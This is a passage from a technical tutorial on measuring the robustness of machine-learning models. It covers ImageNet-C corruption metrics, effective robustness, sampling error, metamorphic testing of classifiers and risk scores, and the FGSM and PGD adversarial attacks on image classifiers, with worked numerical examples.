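A model can have a low mCE just because it makes few errors on any image, clean or corrupted. To isolate the damage done by corruption, Hendrycks and Dietterich also define a relative corruption error, which subtracts the clean error at every level:

$$\text{Relative }CE_c^f=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E_{s,c}^f-E_{\text{clean}}^f\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}-E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\big)}$$

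The average over the 15 corruptions is the relative mCE. In the invented example, the baseline's errors rise by 400 − 5 × 44 = 180 in total, model A's by 125 and model B's by 35. Dividing by the baseline's rise gives a relative corruption error of 69% for A and 19% for B, so B looks far more robust on this measure, although the two models tie on the first.

For the stability tests in ImageNet-P, the flip rate divides a model's flip probability by AlexNet's on the same type of sequence:

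$$FR_p^f=\frac{FP_p^f}{FP_p^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

On scale sequences, for example, dividing ResNet-18's flip probability of 15.6% by AlexNet's 23.5% gives a flip rate of 66%. The mean flip rate (mFR) is the average of these rates over the ten perturbations. Its weights are more uneven than the mCE's. AlexNet's flip probability is 4.9% for brightness and 30.1% for shot noise, so a percentage point on brightness counts about six times as much as one on shot noise.

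The 2019 results show how much the scores disagree. DenseNet-121 and ResNeXt-50 are newer relatives of ResNet, and lower is better in every column.

| Network | Clean error (%) | mCE (%) | Relative mCE (%) | mFR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 122.9 | 66.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 103.9 | 72.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 | 58.0 |
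| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 | 56.4 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9 | 68.2 | 88.6 | 52.4 |

VGG-19 makes fewer errors than ResNet-18 on clean images but has a higher mCE. About a third of that gap comes from pixelation, where VGG-19's corruption error is 102% and ResNet-18's is 80%. VGG-19 does slightly better on fog and brightness. It also has a lower mFR, so its predictions are more stable under small perturbations.

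Two measures of stability can disagree. Hendrycks and Dietterich also measured how much the order of a model's five most likely labels changes from frame to frame. Batch normalization, which rescales a network's internal values, lowered VGG-19's mFR from 66.9% to 65.1% but made its top-five list less stable, raising that score from 78.6% to 80.5%. Their statement that batch normalization made VGG-19 less robust to perturbations is therefore true of the top-five list but not of the top label.

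### Did robustness decline after AlexNet?

Both ResNets have a much lower mCE than AlexNet, but their relative mCE is slightly above 100%. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that corruption robustness "in itself" had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet, and that most of the apparent progress came from better overall accuracy. DenseNet-121 and ResNeXt-50 have a lower relative mCE than AlexNet, so any decline in robustness did not continue.

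The conclusion also depends on correcting for clean error by subtraction. The figures below come from the same published results, averaged over all corruptions without the AlexNet weighting.

| Measure | AlexNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in error from clean to corrupted images | 35.4 points | 37.1 points |
| Corrupted error divided by clean error | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Share of clean accuracy that remains | 37% | 51% |

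ResNet-50 is about as robust as AlexNet by the first measure, clearly less robust by the second, and clearly more robust by the third. The difficulty is partly that AlexNet starts with an error rate of 43.5%, so its error can rise by at most 56.5 points, while ResNet-50's can rise by 76.1. Dividing by the clean error is also a problem, because a very accurate model has a tiny denominator, which inflates the ratio. *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (2026), a benchmark of models that work with sensor data, uses this ratio but also reports the average error under corruption, because a model can be both accurate and fragile.

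### Effective and relative robustness

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, take a different approach to clean accuracy. They use a large group of ordinary models to estimate how accurate a model should be on the altered test set, given its accuracy on the standard one. Effective robustness is the amount by which a model beats that estimate:

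$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test set, acc₂ is accuracy on the altered or newly collected one, and β is the baseline curve.

In an example from Taori and colleagues, one model's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% and another's from 90% to 76%. The second model is still one point more accurate after the shift, but it has lost 14 points, compared with five for the first. Taori and colleagues would call the first more robust. The raw drops are not enough to show this, because a more accurate model might ordinarily lose more points, or fewer, than a less accurate one.

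The baseline supplies the missing comparison. Taori and colleagues fit it in four steps:

1. Take only standard models, which learned from the usual ImageNet training set and have no special robustness training. They had 78.
2. Convert both accuracies of each model to logits, log(x/(1 − x)), which stretch the scale near 0% and 100%.
3. Fit a straight line that predicts the second logit from the first.
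4. Convert the line's predictions back to accuracies.

A logit is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. Suppose the fitted line halves those odds. A model with 80% accuracy has odds of 4 to 1, so the baseline predicts 2 to 1, or 66.7%. At 90% accuracy the odds are 9 to 1, so the baseline predicts 4.5 to 1, or 81.8%. The first model in the example then has an effective robustness of +8.3 points and the second −5.8 points.

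A model can have positive effective robustness and still be a poor choice, because it may have lost accuracy on both test sets. Taori and colleagues therefore also define relative robustness, which compares a model f′ that has had some robustness treatment with the same model f without it:

$$\tau(f')=\text{acc}_2(f')-\text{acc}_2(f)$$

Despite the name, this has little to do with relative mCE, which compares a model's corrupted error with its own clean error.

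In their results on image corruptions, a ResNet-50 trained on adversarially altered images had a clean accuracy of 62.4% and averaged 32.4% under corruption. A version of ShuffleNet, a small standard network, with 60.6% clean accuracy averaged 23.6% under corruption, and one with 69.4% averaged 30.9%. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 therefore did much better under corruption than its clean accuracy would predict. But an ordinary ResNet-50 averaged 41.6% under the same corruptions, so the relative robustness of adversarial training here is −9.2 points. The ordinary model is the better choice for someone who only needs accurate answers on corrupted images.

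### When the baseline fails

Effective robustness depends on how well the fitted line describes ordinary models, and Taori and colleagues give cases where it fits poorly. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 score close to chance on it, and scores climb steeply above ResNet-50's accuracy. A single line would give misleading values on both sides of this bend, so Taori and colleagues fitted two. On one set of video frames, the line explained only 83% of the variation between models, possibly because the video categories do not match ImageNet's well and the set has only 2,530 images. They also warn that for other shifts, expected accuracy may depend on a network's architecture or other factors as well as its clean accuracy.

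Differences in training data cause a more serious problem. The curve assumes that accuracy on the ImageNet test set fairly measures how well a model does on images like those it was trained on, but models like CLIP are trained on captioned pictures from the web. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and Balashankar, 2023) controls for accuracy on several test sets that together cover the training data of all the models. This correction shrinks the large effective robustness that earlier work had found for these models, so some of it may have come from the choice of baseline.

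### Shifts of continuous strength

A good average can hide a change in the order of models as the shift gets stronger. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, test for this with images from Stable Diffusion, a program that generates pictures from text. They first adjust the generator so that its pictures look more like ImageNet's. Then, for each of 100 object classes and 14 shifts, such as heavy snow or a painting style, they train a small set of extra weights that moves the picture towards the shift. The generator's weights become

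$$\theta^*=\theta+s\,\theta_{\text{LoRA}}$$

where θ contains the original weights, θ_LoRA the extra ones and s is the strength, which can take any value. The published test set uses six strengths from 0 to 2.5. To keep the layout of the picture roughly constant, the extra weights are inactive during the first quarter of the generation process. An automatic filter then removes pictures that no longer seem to show the right object, leaving 32,028 at each strength.

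Dünkel and colleagues ran more than 40 classifiers on these images. In the painting style, a standard vision transformer lost less accuracy than four other architectures at low strength but more at high strength. In the cartoon style, the ranking stayed the same at every strength. The researchers found similar changes in ranking when they applied ImageNet-C's contrast corruption at seven levels, so the effect isn't limited to generated images.

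Their averages over all 14 shifts also contain a reversal. ConvNeXt-B is a modern convolutional network trained on ImageNet.

| Accuracy (%) at strength | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 93 | 93 | 92 | 89 | 85 | 79 | 89 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 87 | 88 | 88 | 87 | 86 | 81 | 86 |

ConvNeXt-B has the better mean, but CLIP does better at the two highest strengths. The mean corruption errors, again relative to AlexNet, are 36% for ConvNeXt-B and 42% for CLIP. The relative mean corruption errors are in the opposite order, at 69% for ConvNeXt-B and 23% for CLIP.

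Continuous strength also lets one find a failure point, the lowest strength at which a model misclassifies a given picture. Failures accumulated gradually with snow, while many of those in the cartoon style occurred around strength 1.5, perhaps because "comic book" is itself an ImageNet class and the models switched to it. If so, some of those answers were partly reasonable. Dünkel and colleagues acknowledge that the generator can change other things besides the intended shift, so not every failure is due to snow or style alone.

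The baseline for effective robustness also changes with the strength of the shift. For the graffiti style, for example, the fitted line relating clean to shifted accuracy became steeper as the shift grew stronger. A baseline fitted at one severity level may therefore give wrong values at another.

### Mean, worst corruption or full curve

The mean suits a model that will be used on many kinds of corruption, but it can be badly wrong when its weights don't match the conditions of use. Models A and B have the same average error of 50% over the five levels. If 90% of the corrupted images the models receive in use are at level 1 and 10% are at level 5, A's error is 33.2% and B's is 46%. If the proportions are reversed, A's error is 74.8% and B's is 54%. *The Flaw of Averages* (Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi, 2025) describes a similar problem in language-model benchmarks, where an overall score can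 hide weak performance in some subject areas.

The worst corruption is a better guide when one kind of failure is enough to make a system unusable. But a tester can make the worst-case figure worse for every model by adding a harsher corruption, and which corruption is worst depends on the score. ResNet-50 does worst on impulse noise by raw error (about 77%), but on frosted-glass blur by corruption error (89% of AlexNet's error). *Reliable Virtual Sensing* instead compares the worst case with a fixed reference, the error of a naive baseline that always predicts the average of the training data. It finds the severity at which a model's error crosses the baseline's. This can reveal a collapse at low severity under the most damaging condition, which an average would hide.

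Plotting accuracy against severity for each corruption shows where one model overtakes another and where accuracy drops sharply, and readers can apply their own weights to the results. However, the curves do not give a single ranking, and 15 per model are a lot to compare. Dünkel and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy at several strengths rather than only one aggregate. The most useful report gives the clean error, the plain error rate for every corruption and severity, and a mean for quick comparison, because readers can calculate all the other scores from these. For attacks, the corresponding curve plots accuracy against the perturbation budget.

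### Sampling error and repeated draws

Each of these scores is an estimate from a finite number of images. For an accuracy p measured on n independent images, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

$$p\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 60% accuracy on 1,000 images, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4/1,000) = 3.0 percentage points, so the confidence interval runs from 57.0% to 63.0%. On 10,000 images the margin is 1.0 point, about a third as large, and the interval runs from 59.0% to 61.0%.

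Testing two models on the same images usually allows a more precise comparison than their separate intervals suggest. Suppose one model scores 60% and another 63% on the same 1,000 images, with only the first right on 35 images and only the second right on 65. Treating the results as independent gives a difference of 3.0 ± 4.3 points, which could easily be due to chance. Using the 100 images where only one model is right narrows this to 3.0 ± 2.0 points, so the difference is probably not due to chance.

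Dünkel and colleagues count two models as tied when their one-sigma intervals, which extend one standard error either way, overlap. This test is fairly loose, since it would separate two equally good models about 16% of the time if their errors were independent. The figure is probably lower because the models share test images, but with many models, shifts and strengths, a few of the small changes in rank may still be due to chance.

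When a corruption has a random element, a second draw of noise on the same photographs gives a slightly different score. Averaging over repeated draws reduces this variation but not the error from testing on a limited sample of photographs. For example, suppose that under noise a model always classifies 50% of 1,000 photographs correctly, always gets 30% wrong, and gets the other 20% right half the time. Its expected accuracy is 60%, with a margin of error of 3.0 points for one draw. Ten draws per photograph reduce the margin only to 2.7 points, and more draws would barely reduce it further. A tester who treats the resulting 10,000 images as independent would report a margin of 1.0 point, which is far too small.

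The spread between repeated runs is misleading for the same reason. In this example, scores from different noise seeds would have a standard deviation of 0.7 points, less than half the true standard error of 1.5 for a single run. ImageNet-C likewise reuses each photograph many times. A better method is to resample the photographs at random, keeping all the corrupted versions of each one together, and recompute the score each time. The spread of the recomputed scores gives an interval for the mCE or any other summary.

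## Metamorphic relations: testing without known correct answers

Every image in ImageNet-C has a known label because it was made from a labelled photograph. Many systems don't have correct answers to test against. A hospital knows which patients died, but not whether 32% was the right estimate of one patient's risk of dying. Nobody has recorded the correct steering angle for every moment of every drive.

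This is the oracle problem, where testers lack an oracle, or a way to tell a correct output from an incorrect one. Liu, Kuo and colleagues, in *How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?*, also include cases where an oracle exists but takes too many resources to use. The problem is older than machine learning. Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2004), in *Metamorphic Testing and Beyond*, give as examples cryptography programs, whose arithmetic on very large numbers takes a lot of work to verify, and compilers, where a tester would have to decide whether two versions of a program are equivalent.

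### Turning one passing test into another

Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed comparing several runs of the same program instead of judging one run alone. They had noticed that testers usually discard a test once the program passes it, although the result can suggest further tests. In one of their examples, a faulty search program correctly finds 25 in the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40. But it skips an entry whenever it moves to the right half of a list, so it reports that 18 and 40 are missing. A tester who then searches for the neighbours of 25 finds the fault.

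Anyone can check the answer in that example by looking at the list. In their shortest-path example, checking that a large network contains no shorter route is about as hard as finding the route. But if every link has the same length in both directions, the shortest distance from x to y must equal the shortest distance from y to x. If the program gives two different distances, at least one of them is wrong.

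The best-known example today is the sine function, for which sin(π − x) = sin(x), or sin(180° − x) = sin(x) in degrees. Chen, Kuo and colleagues describe a program that returns 0.8415 for 57.3 degrees. A tester without a table of sines cannot tell whether this is right, but can run the program again on 180 − 57.3 = 122.7 degrees. The program returns 0.8402, so it has a fault. (The wrong answer is the second one, but the comparison alone does not reveal that.)

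They also tested a faulty sine program at 0, 30, 45, 60 and 90 degrees, where the correct values are well known, and it got all five right. But when they checked ten relations at each angle, 25 of the 50 checks failed. Some relations failed far more often than others. One that combines three angles failed all five times, sin(π − x) = sin(x) failed twice, and sin(x + 2π) = sin(x) never failed.

Tests on 21 deliberately broken shortest-path programs suggest a reason for such differences. Swapping the start and end points exposed more faults than renumbering the points of the network. After renumbering, the program follows much the same steps as before and tends to repeat its mistake, while a search from the other end follows different steps. Chen, Kuo and colleagues therefore recommend relations that make the second run as different as possible from the first.

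### The formal definition

Let f be the function that a program or model is supposed to compute, with inputs from a set X and outputs in a set Y. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* defines a metamorphic relation as a necessary property of f that links two or more inputs and their outputs:

$$R\subset X^n\times Y^n,\qquad n\ge 2$$

The system satisfies the relation on inputs x₁, …, xₙ if the list (x₁, …, xₙ, f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)) belongs to R. The first k inputs are the source inputs, and the tester constructs the rest, the follow-up inputs, from them. The tester may also use the source outputs, as in the search example, where finding the neighbours of 25 requires its position. All n inputs form a metamorphic group.

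For the sine relation, n = 2 and k = 1, and R contains every list (x₁, x₂, y₁, y₂) in which x₂ = π − x₁ and y₁ = y₂. Relations can involve more runs. *PSALM* (2025) gives one with five:

$$\sin(x+y)=\sin x\,\sin(90^\circ-y)+\sin y\,\sin(90^\circ-x)$$

Its source inputs are x and y, and its follow-up inputs are x + y, 90° − x and 90° − y.

"Necessary" means that every correct program satisfies the relation, so a violation proves that the program has a fault, provided the relation is valid. Validity is harder to guarantee for photographs and sentences than for the sine function. Satisfying the relation does not prove that the program is correct, since an incorrect program can satisfy it too.

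Tests of machine-learning models mostly use one source input and one follow-up input. *DeepRoad* (2018), a paper on testing driving models, writes this simpler kind of relation in a form equivalent to

$$f(T(x))=S(f(x))$$

where T is the change to the input and S is the change that should follow in the output.

### Running a test

A metamorphic test of a trained model has five steps:

1. Choose the source inputs, which can be unlabelled.
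2. Apply the transformation T to each one to make a follow-up input.
3. Run the model on both inputs.
4. Check the two outputs against the relation, allowing for any stated tolerance.
5. Divide the number of violations by the number of groups tested.

The result is the violation rate:

$$VR=\frac{\text{number of groups that violate the relation}}{\text{number of groups tested}}$$

The flip probability in ImageNet-P is a violation rate for the relation "the label stays the same".

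The choice of relation determines what step 4 compares. Three types cover most tests.

| Type | Relation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invariance | f(T(x)) = f(x) | A synonym leaves the sentiment label unchanged |
| Equivariance | f(T(x)) = S(f(x)) | A box around a car moves with the image |
| Direction | f(T(x)) ≥ f(x) − ε | A risk score does not fall when a risk factor rises |

Here ε is a tolerance, not a perturbation budget. Some directional relations require the label to change instead of requiring an inequality. For example, the label should change from positive to negative when a reviewer's "good" becomes "not good".

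Testing equivariance requires a careful comparison of the expected and actual outputs. Suppose a detector draws a box around a car from pixel 100 to pixel 180, and the tester shifts the photograph 20 pixels to the right. The new box should run from 120 to 200. Testers often compare boxes by intersection over union, the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If the detector leaves its box in the old place, the shared width is 60 pixels and the total width is 100, so the score is 0.6, and a tester who accepts any score above 0.5 would miss the error.

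Object detectors also have to satisfy invariance relations. In *Uncertainty-aware Metamorphic Testing for Robust Object Detection Models*, Wang, Ishimoto and colleagues paste an extra object into a photograph near the object under test, for example a phone beside a man. The man has not moved, so the model should still detect him, give him the same class and draw nearly the same box around him. They bring the pasted object closer in five steps, with 100 insertions at each distance. They start only from objects that the model already detects with a score above 0.7. Without that condition, many of the failures could be objects that the model never detected reliably.

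### A patient's age and predicted risk

Directional relations suit medical risk scores, because doctors often know which way a risk should move without knowing its exact value. *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models* (Wu, E and Chen, 2026) proposes twelve relations for models that predict death, sudden deterioration or sepsis in intensive care. Ten are directional, and the other two require the prediction to stay nearly the same when the tester changes the type of unit or the patient's recorded race or ethnicity.

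One of the ten relations requires that adding ten years to a patient's age not lower the predicted risk of death by more than a set tolerance. Suppose a model gives a patient a risk of 0.32 and the tolerance is 0.02. The tester adds ten years to the age, leaves the rest of the record unchanged and runs the model again. The new score satisfies the relation if it is at least 0.30. A score of 0.31 passes, although the risk has fallen slightly, and a score of 0.27 is a violation.

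Wu and colleagues have not yet run these relations on intensive-care data. They plan to first ask physicians to review each relation and to check its direction against real patient records. In their pilot, they predicted heart disease using a much simpler dataset from Cleveland, with 303 patients and 13 inputs per patient. They trained three models on 80% of the patients and tested them on the other 61. Each model ranked patients fairly well, as measured by AUROC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than one without it.

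The pilot used five relations, with a tolerance of 0.01 for the directional ones and 0.05 for the change of sex. ST depression is a feature of the heart's electrical trace that can indicate disease.

| Violation rate (%) | Logistic regression | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age + 5 years | 0.0 | 32.8 | 39.3 |
| Resting blood pressure + 15 | 67.2 | 31.1 | 49.2 |
| Cholesterol + 30 | 80.3 | 45.9 | 29.5 |
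| ST depression + 1 | 86.9 | 77.0 | 77.0 |
| Sex swapped | 86.9 | 63.9 | 27.9 |
| *AUROC* | *0.871* | *0.900* | *0.849* |

With 61 patients, the margin of error on these rates is up to 13 percentage points. In the logistic regression model, a fixed rise in one input shifts the log-odds of disease by the same amount for everyone, so higher blood pressure lowers the predicted risk either for all patients or for none. The model's 67.2% violation rate comes from one coefficient with the wrong sign, which lowered the predicted risk for all 61 patients, by more than 0.01 for 41 of them and by too little to count as a violation for the other 20.

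This many changes in the wrong direction are suspicious in models that rank patients well. The documentation for the original Cleveland data lists 139 of the 303 patients, or 46%, as having heart disease, but Wu and colleagues report a positive rate of 54.5%, close to the share of patients without it. If they used a copy of the data in which 1 means "healthy", their models were predicting health, and many of the violations come from the reversed labels. AUROC could not have revealed this, because the test labels would be reversed too, but a directional relation can. The pilot would then support the method more strongly than its own interpretation of the results suggests.

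The pilot's other experiment is less convincing. Wu and colleagues reversed the sign of every blood pressure reading, so that 130 became −130, and retrained the models. AUROC changed by at most 0.007, while the violation rate for blood pressure fell to zero from between 31% and 67%. But their software excludes records with physically impossible values, and this simple range check found the fault. It excluded all 61 patients, so the software never tested the relation. The researchers explain this in the paper, but in the abstract they still present the shift as evidence for metamorphic testing. Testers can avoid this confusion by always reporting the number of groups tested next to the violation rate.

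### Early systems for driving and text

*DeepXplore* (2017), one of the first widely known tools for testing deep networks without labels, gives the same input to several models built for the same task and looks for disagreements. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018) describes this as a pseudo-oracle, because the other models stand in for the missing correct answer. This method is not strictly metamorphic testing, which compares one model's outputs on different inputs, and it cannot reveal an error that all the models share.

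DeepXplore searches for its inputs by gradient ascent, which repeatedly adjusts an input in the direction that most increases a target quantity. Its target combines the disagreement between models with neuron coverage, the share of a network's units that at least one test input activates. The idea of neuron coverage comes from ordinary software testing, where testers try to run every line of code. DeepXplore's inputs achieved 34.4% higher neuron coverage than the same number of randomly chosen inputs and 33.2% higher than adversarial ones.

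*DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) applied metamorphic relations to three models from Udacity's self-driving competition that choose a steering angle from camera images. DeepTest alters the images in nine ways, including rain, fog, blur and small rotations, and favours combinations that activate new neurons. Starting from 100 images, this raised one network's neuron coverage, the share of its neurons activated, from 46% to 88%. However, coverage was a doubtful guide to behaviour, because its rank correlation with the steering angle was 0.78 for one model but about −0.1 for the other two.

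The obvious relation is that the steering angle should stay the same in rain or fog. Tian and colleagues found it too strict, since a car can safely steer at slightly different angles. They replaced it with

$$(\hat\theta_i-\theta'_i)^2\le\lambda\,\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{orig}}$$

where θ̂ᵢ is the angle that a human driver chose for image i, θ′ᵢ is the model's angle for the altered image, MSE_orig is the model's mean squared error on the original images, and λ sets the tolerance. The use of human angles means that this version does need labels.

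They reported thousands of erroneous behaviours across the three models. The models' mean squared error was 0.41 on images that violated the relation, compared with 0.035 on their originals. Part of that gap follows from the definition of a violation, which requires a large error.

Large rotations were a problem because they may change the correct steering angle. Tian and colleagues therefore reported bugs only for settings where the average error stayed close to the error on the original images. This filter removes false alarms, but it can also remove the worst failures. If heavy fog made a model steer badly on nearly every image, the average error would rise sharply and the filter would discard that setting.

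Researchers in language processing adopted the same approach. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) introduces CheckList, a method that includes invariance and directional tests, both inspired by metamorphic testing. In an invariance test, for example, swapping one place name for another or adding a typing error should not change the sentiment a model predicts for a review. Both kinds of test work on unlabelled text. CheckList's third kind, the minimum functionality test, uses a small set of simple labelled examples to test a single skill.

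### Program code and sentiment

Invariance relations suit program code because a tester can often guarantee that a rewrite leaves the program's behaviour unchanged. Common rewrites rename variables, replace a for loop with an equivalent while loop, insert code that never runs or reorder independent statements. A model that detects security flaws should give the same answer before and after the rewrite. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* reviews 45 studies of this kind, all of which tested only robustness, not fairness or other qualities.

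The studies choose rewrites differently, which makes their violation rates hard to compare. Some apply one rewrite to each program, while others try many or use the model's gradients to search for one that changes the answer. Suppose each renaming of a variable has an independent 2% chance of changing a model's answer. For the same model, a tester who tries one renaming per program finds violations in 2% of programs, while one who tries 50 per program and counts any change finds them in about 64%. Trying many rewrites is already close to an adversarial attack.

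The review also found that studies vary in how much detail they give, even about variable renaming. It recommends reporting how often the rewritten code compiles, how natural it looks and how uncertain the scores are.

In ordinary language, a rewrite is not guaranteed to preserve meaning. *Metamorphic Testing for Evaluating Robustness of Sentiment Analysis Models* (Karanam and Bhargav, 2026) tested DistilBERT, a small language model, on about 200 sentences. The model had been trained to label film reviews as positive or negative.

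| Change to the sentence | Expected label | Share that met the expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym | same | 100.0% |
| Typing error | same | 98.5% |
| Word order | same | 96.5% |
| Negation | opposite | 28.5% |

The paper says that typing errors noticeably reduced consistency while changes in word order had little effect, but in its results, word-order changes reduced consistency slightly more than typing errors did. Synonyms got a perfect score, but with only 200 sentences, the true violation rate could still be as high as about 1.5%.

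The test sentences are too poor to measure whether the model understands "not". Karanam and Bhargav interpret its low negation score as a failure to do so, and the model may well have this weakness. But their program added negation by simple templates, and one result begins "not the heavy-handed film is almost laughable". The correct label for that sentence is hard to determine. Their list of sample violations includes this sentence and another negated one, even though both labels changed from negative to positive, as the relation requires. Some of the word-order changes also produced broken English, such as "seems it like i have been waiting".

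### Setting the tolerance

A violation may come from a tolerance that is too tight. Two correct sine calculations can differ in the last digit because of rounding, so a test for exact equality would report faults that do not exist. If the tolerance is too loose, the test misses real faults. In the blood pressure test, the logistic regression had a violation rate of 67.2% with a tolerance of 0.01. The same model would have had a rate of 100% with a tolerance of zero, and 0% with a tolerance larger than the biggest fall in any patient's score.

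Testers can choose a tolerance in several ways. They can run the model twice on the same input to see how much its output varies by chance. Tian and colleagues based their tolerance on the model's ordinary error. For a risk score, the natural choice is the smallest change that could affect treatment. If doctors act at a risk of 0.30, a fall from 0.32 to 0.27 matters more than one from 0.12 to 0.07, although both are falls of 0.05. Where no single tolerance is clearly right, the tester can report the violation rate at several and let readers choose.

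### When a wrong model passes

A metamorphic test can miss a model that is consistently wrong, whatever tolerance is used. A classifier that gives every input the same label passes every invariance test and gets a perfect stability score. A negation test would catch a sentiment model that does this, but not one that gets every label backwards.

A program that computes the sine function incorrectly can still satisfy many metamorphic relations. One that returns −sin(x) satisfies all ten of the relations that Chen, Kuo and colleagues used, at every angle. The five-run relation from *PSALM* catches this fault, because the minus signs cancel on one side of the equation and not on the other. But a program that returns sin(5x) satisfies all eleven relations and gives the correct values at 0, 30 and 90 degrees. One labelled case at 45 degrees reveals the fault, since the program returns −0.71 instead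 of 0.71.

Testers therefore check known answers as well as relations. Chen, Kuo and colleagues recommend using both special inputs with known outputs and random inputs without them. Their faulty program gave correct outputs at all five well-known angles but failed the relations, whereas a program that computes sin(5x) satisfies the relations but fails the test at those angles. For text classifiers, CheckList's minimum functionality tests supply the labelled cases, and a few clearly positive and negative sentences are enough to expose a model with reversed labels.

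Labels for the source inputs are especially useful in an invariance test, because the same label applies to the follow-up input. If a model gives the same answer before and after the change for 950 of 1,000 images, its violation rate is 5%. But if 120 of those 950 answers don't match the labels, the model is both stable and correct on only 83% of the images. Labelling a random sample of the sources is enough to estimate that figure, and takes far less work than labelling all of them.

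## Adversarial attacks as a search for the worst nearby input

The standard adversarial attacks on image classifiers use optimisation to search for a damaging change. They differ mainly in the quantity they optimise and how they search.

### Two forms of the problem

The first form fixes the budget ε and asks for the largest loss within it:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon} L(f(x+\delta),y)$$

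The loss L rises as the model's output gets worse for the correct label y. L is usually cross-entropy, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. This loss is 0.11 when p_y is 90% and 2.30 when p_y is 10%. The changed image x + δ must also be a valid image, with every pixel between 0 and 1.

The loss is only a proxy for whether the predicted label changes, which is what the tester wants to know. For example, a ten-class model classifies an input correctly if it gives the correct label a probability of 30% and splits the rest evenly among the other nine, but misclassifies it if it gives the correct label 45% and a single other label 55%. The cross-entropy is higher in the first case, even though the model's answer is right.

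The second form asks for the smallest change that causes an error:

$$r(x)=\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_p\quad\text{such that}\quad f(x+\delta)\ne y$$

Attacks on this problem are called minimum-norm attacks. An error exists within a budget ε exactly when ε is at least the distance r(x), so knowing r(x) answers the question for every budget. But Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *RobustBench* that computing exact robustness is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. Attackers therefore search for r(x) approximately, usually by following the gradient.

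### The fast gradient sign method

The gradient g of the loss lists how fast the loss rises as each input value rises. An attacker with white-box access can get all of these numbers in one backward pass through the network, the same calculation that developers use in training. Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into an attack by treating the loss as a linear function near the image:

$$L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+\sum_i g_i\delta_i$$

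Under an L-infinity budget, the attacker can choose each δᵢ separately, anywhere between −ε and ε. The term gᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ has the full size ε and the same sign as gᵢ. The best change is therefore

$$\delta=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$$

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Under an L2 budget, the changes to all input values count toward one total, and the same reasoning gives δ = εg/‖g‖₂, which makes the largest changes to the input values that affect the loss most.

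For a linear classifier such as the car example, FGSM finds the exact worst case. For a deep network it only approximates the worst case, but it often still causes many errors. Goodfellow and colleagues used it with ε = 0.1 on a convolutional network for CIFAR-10. The network misclassified 87.15% of the altered images and gave its wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that FGSM was designed to be fast, not to find the smallest or most damaging change. If the gradient changes direction within the budget, one large step can miss the worst input.

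### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack. For an L-infinity budget, it works as follows:

1. Pick a random starting point within ε of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
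3. Move every input value by a step size α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project the result back into the allowed region. For each value that is now more than ε from the original, use the nearest allowed value, and keep all pixels between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of iterations.
6. Restart from a new random point if the model still answers correctly.

Steps 2 to 4 amount to

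$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t,y))\big)$$

where Π is the projection. (The attack climbs the loss, so "descent" is a slightly odd name. It comes from viewing the attack as descent on the negative loss.) The restarts are there because the loss can have several peaks within the budget, and a run that starts near a low one may never leave it. The model fails the test on that image if any of the runs finds an error.

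A classifier with two inputs shows what the extra steps gain. It computes the score

$$s=x_2(x_1-1.5)+1$$

and answers "A" if s is positive and "B" otherwise. The original input is (2, 2), the correct answer is A, and s = 2. The budget is ε = 1, so each input may end up anywhere from 1 to 3. The cross-entropy loss rises whenever s falls, so the attacker wants to lower s. The gradient of s is (x₂, x₁ − 1.5), and the attacker moves each input against its sign.

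At the original input, the gradient of s is (2, 0.5). Both components are positive, so FGSM lowers both coordinates by 1 and reaches (1, 1). The score there is 0.5 and the answer is still A.

PGD, with a step size of 0.7 and a random start at (1.9, 2.5), goes like this:

| Stage | Point | Score | Gradient of the score | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | (1.9, 2.5) | 2.00 | (2.5, 0.4) | lower both by 0.7 |
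| After step 1 | (1.2, 1.8) | 0.46 | (1.8, −0.3) | lower x₁, raise x₂ |
| Step 2, before projection | (0.5, 2.5) | outside the budget | – | bring x₁ back to 1 |
| Step 2, after projection | (1.0, 2.5) | −0.25 | (2.5, −0.5) | – |

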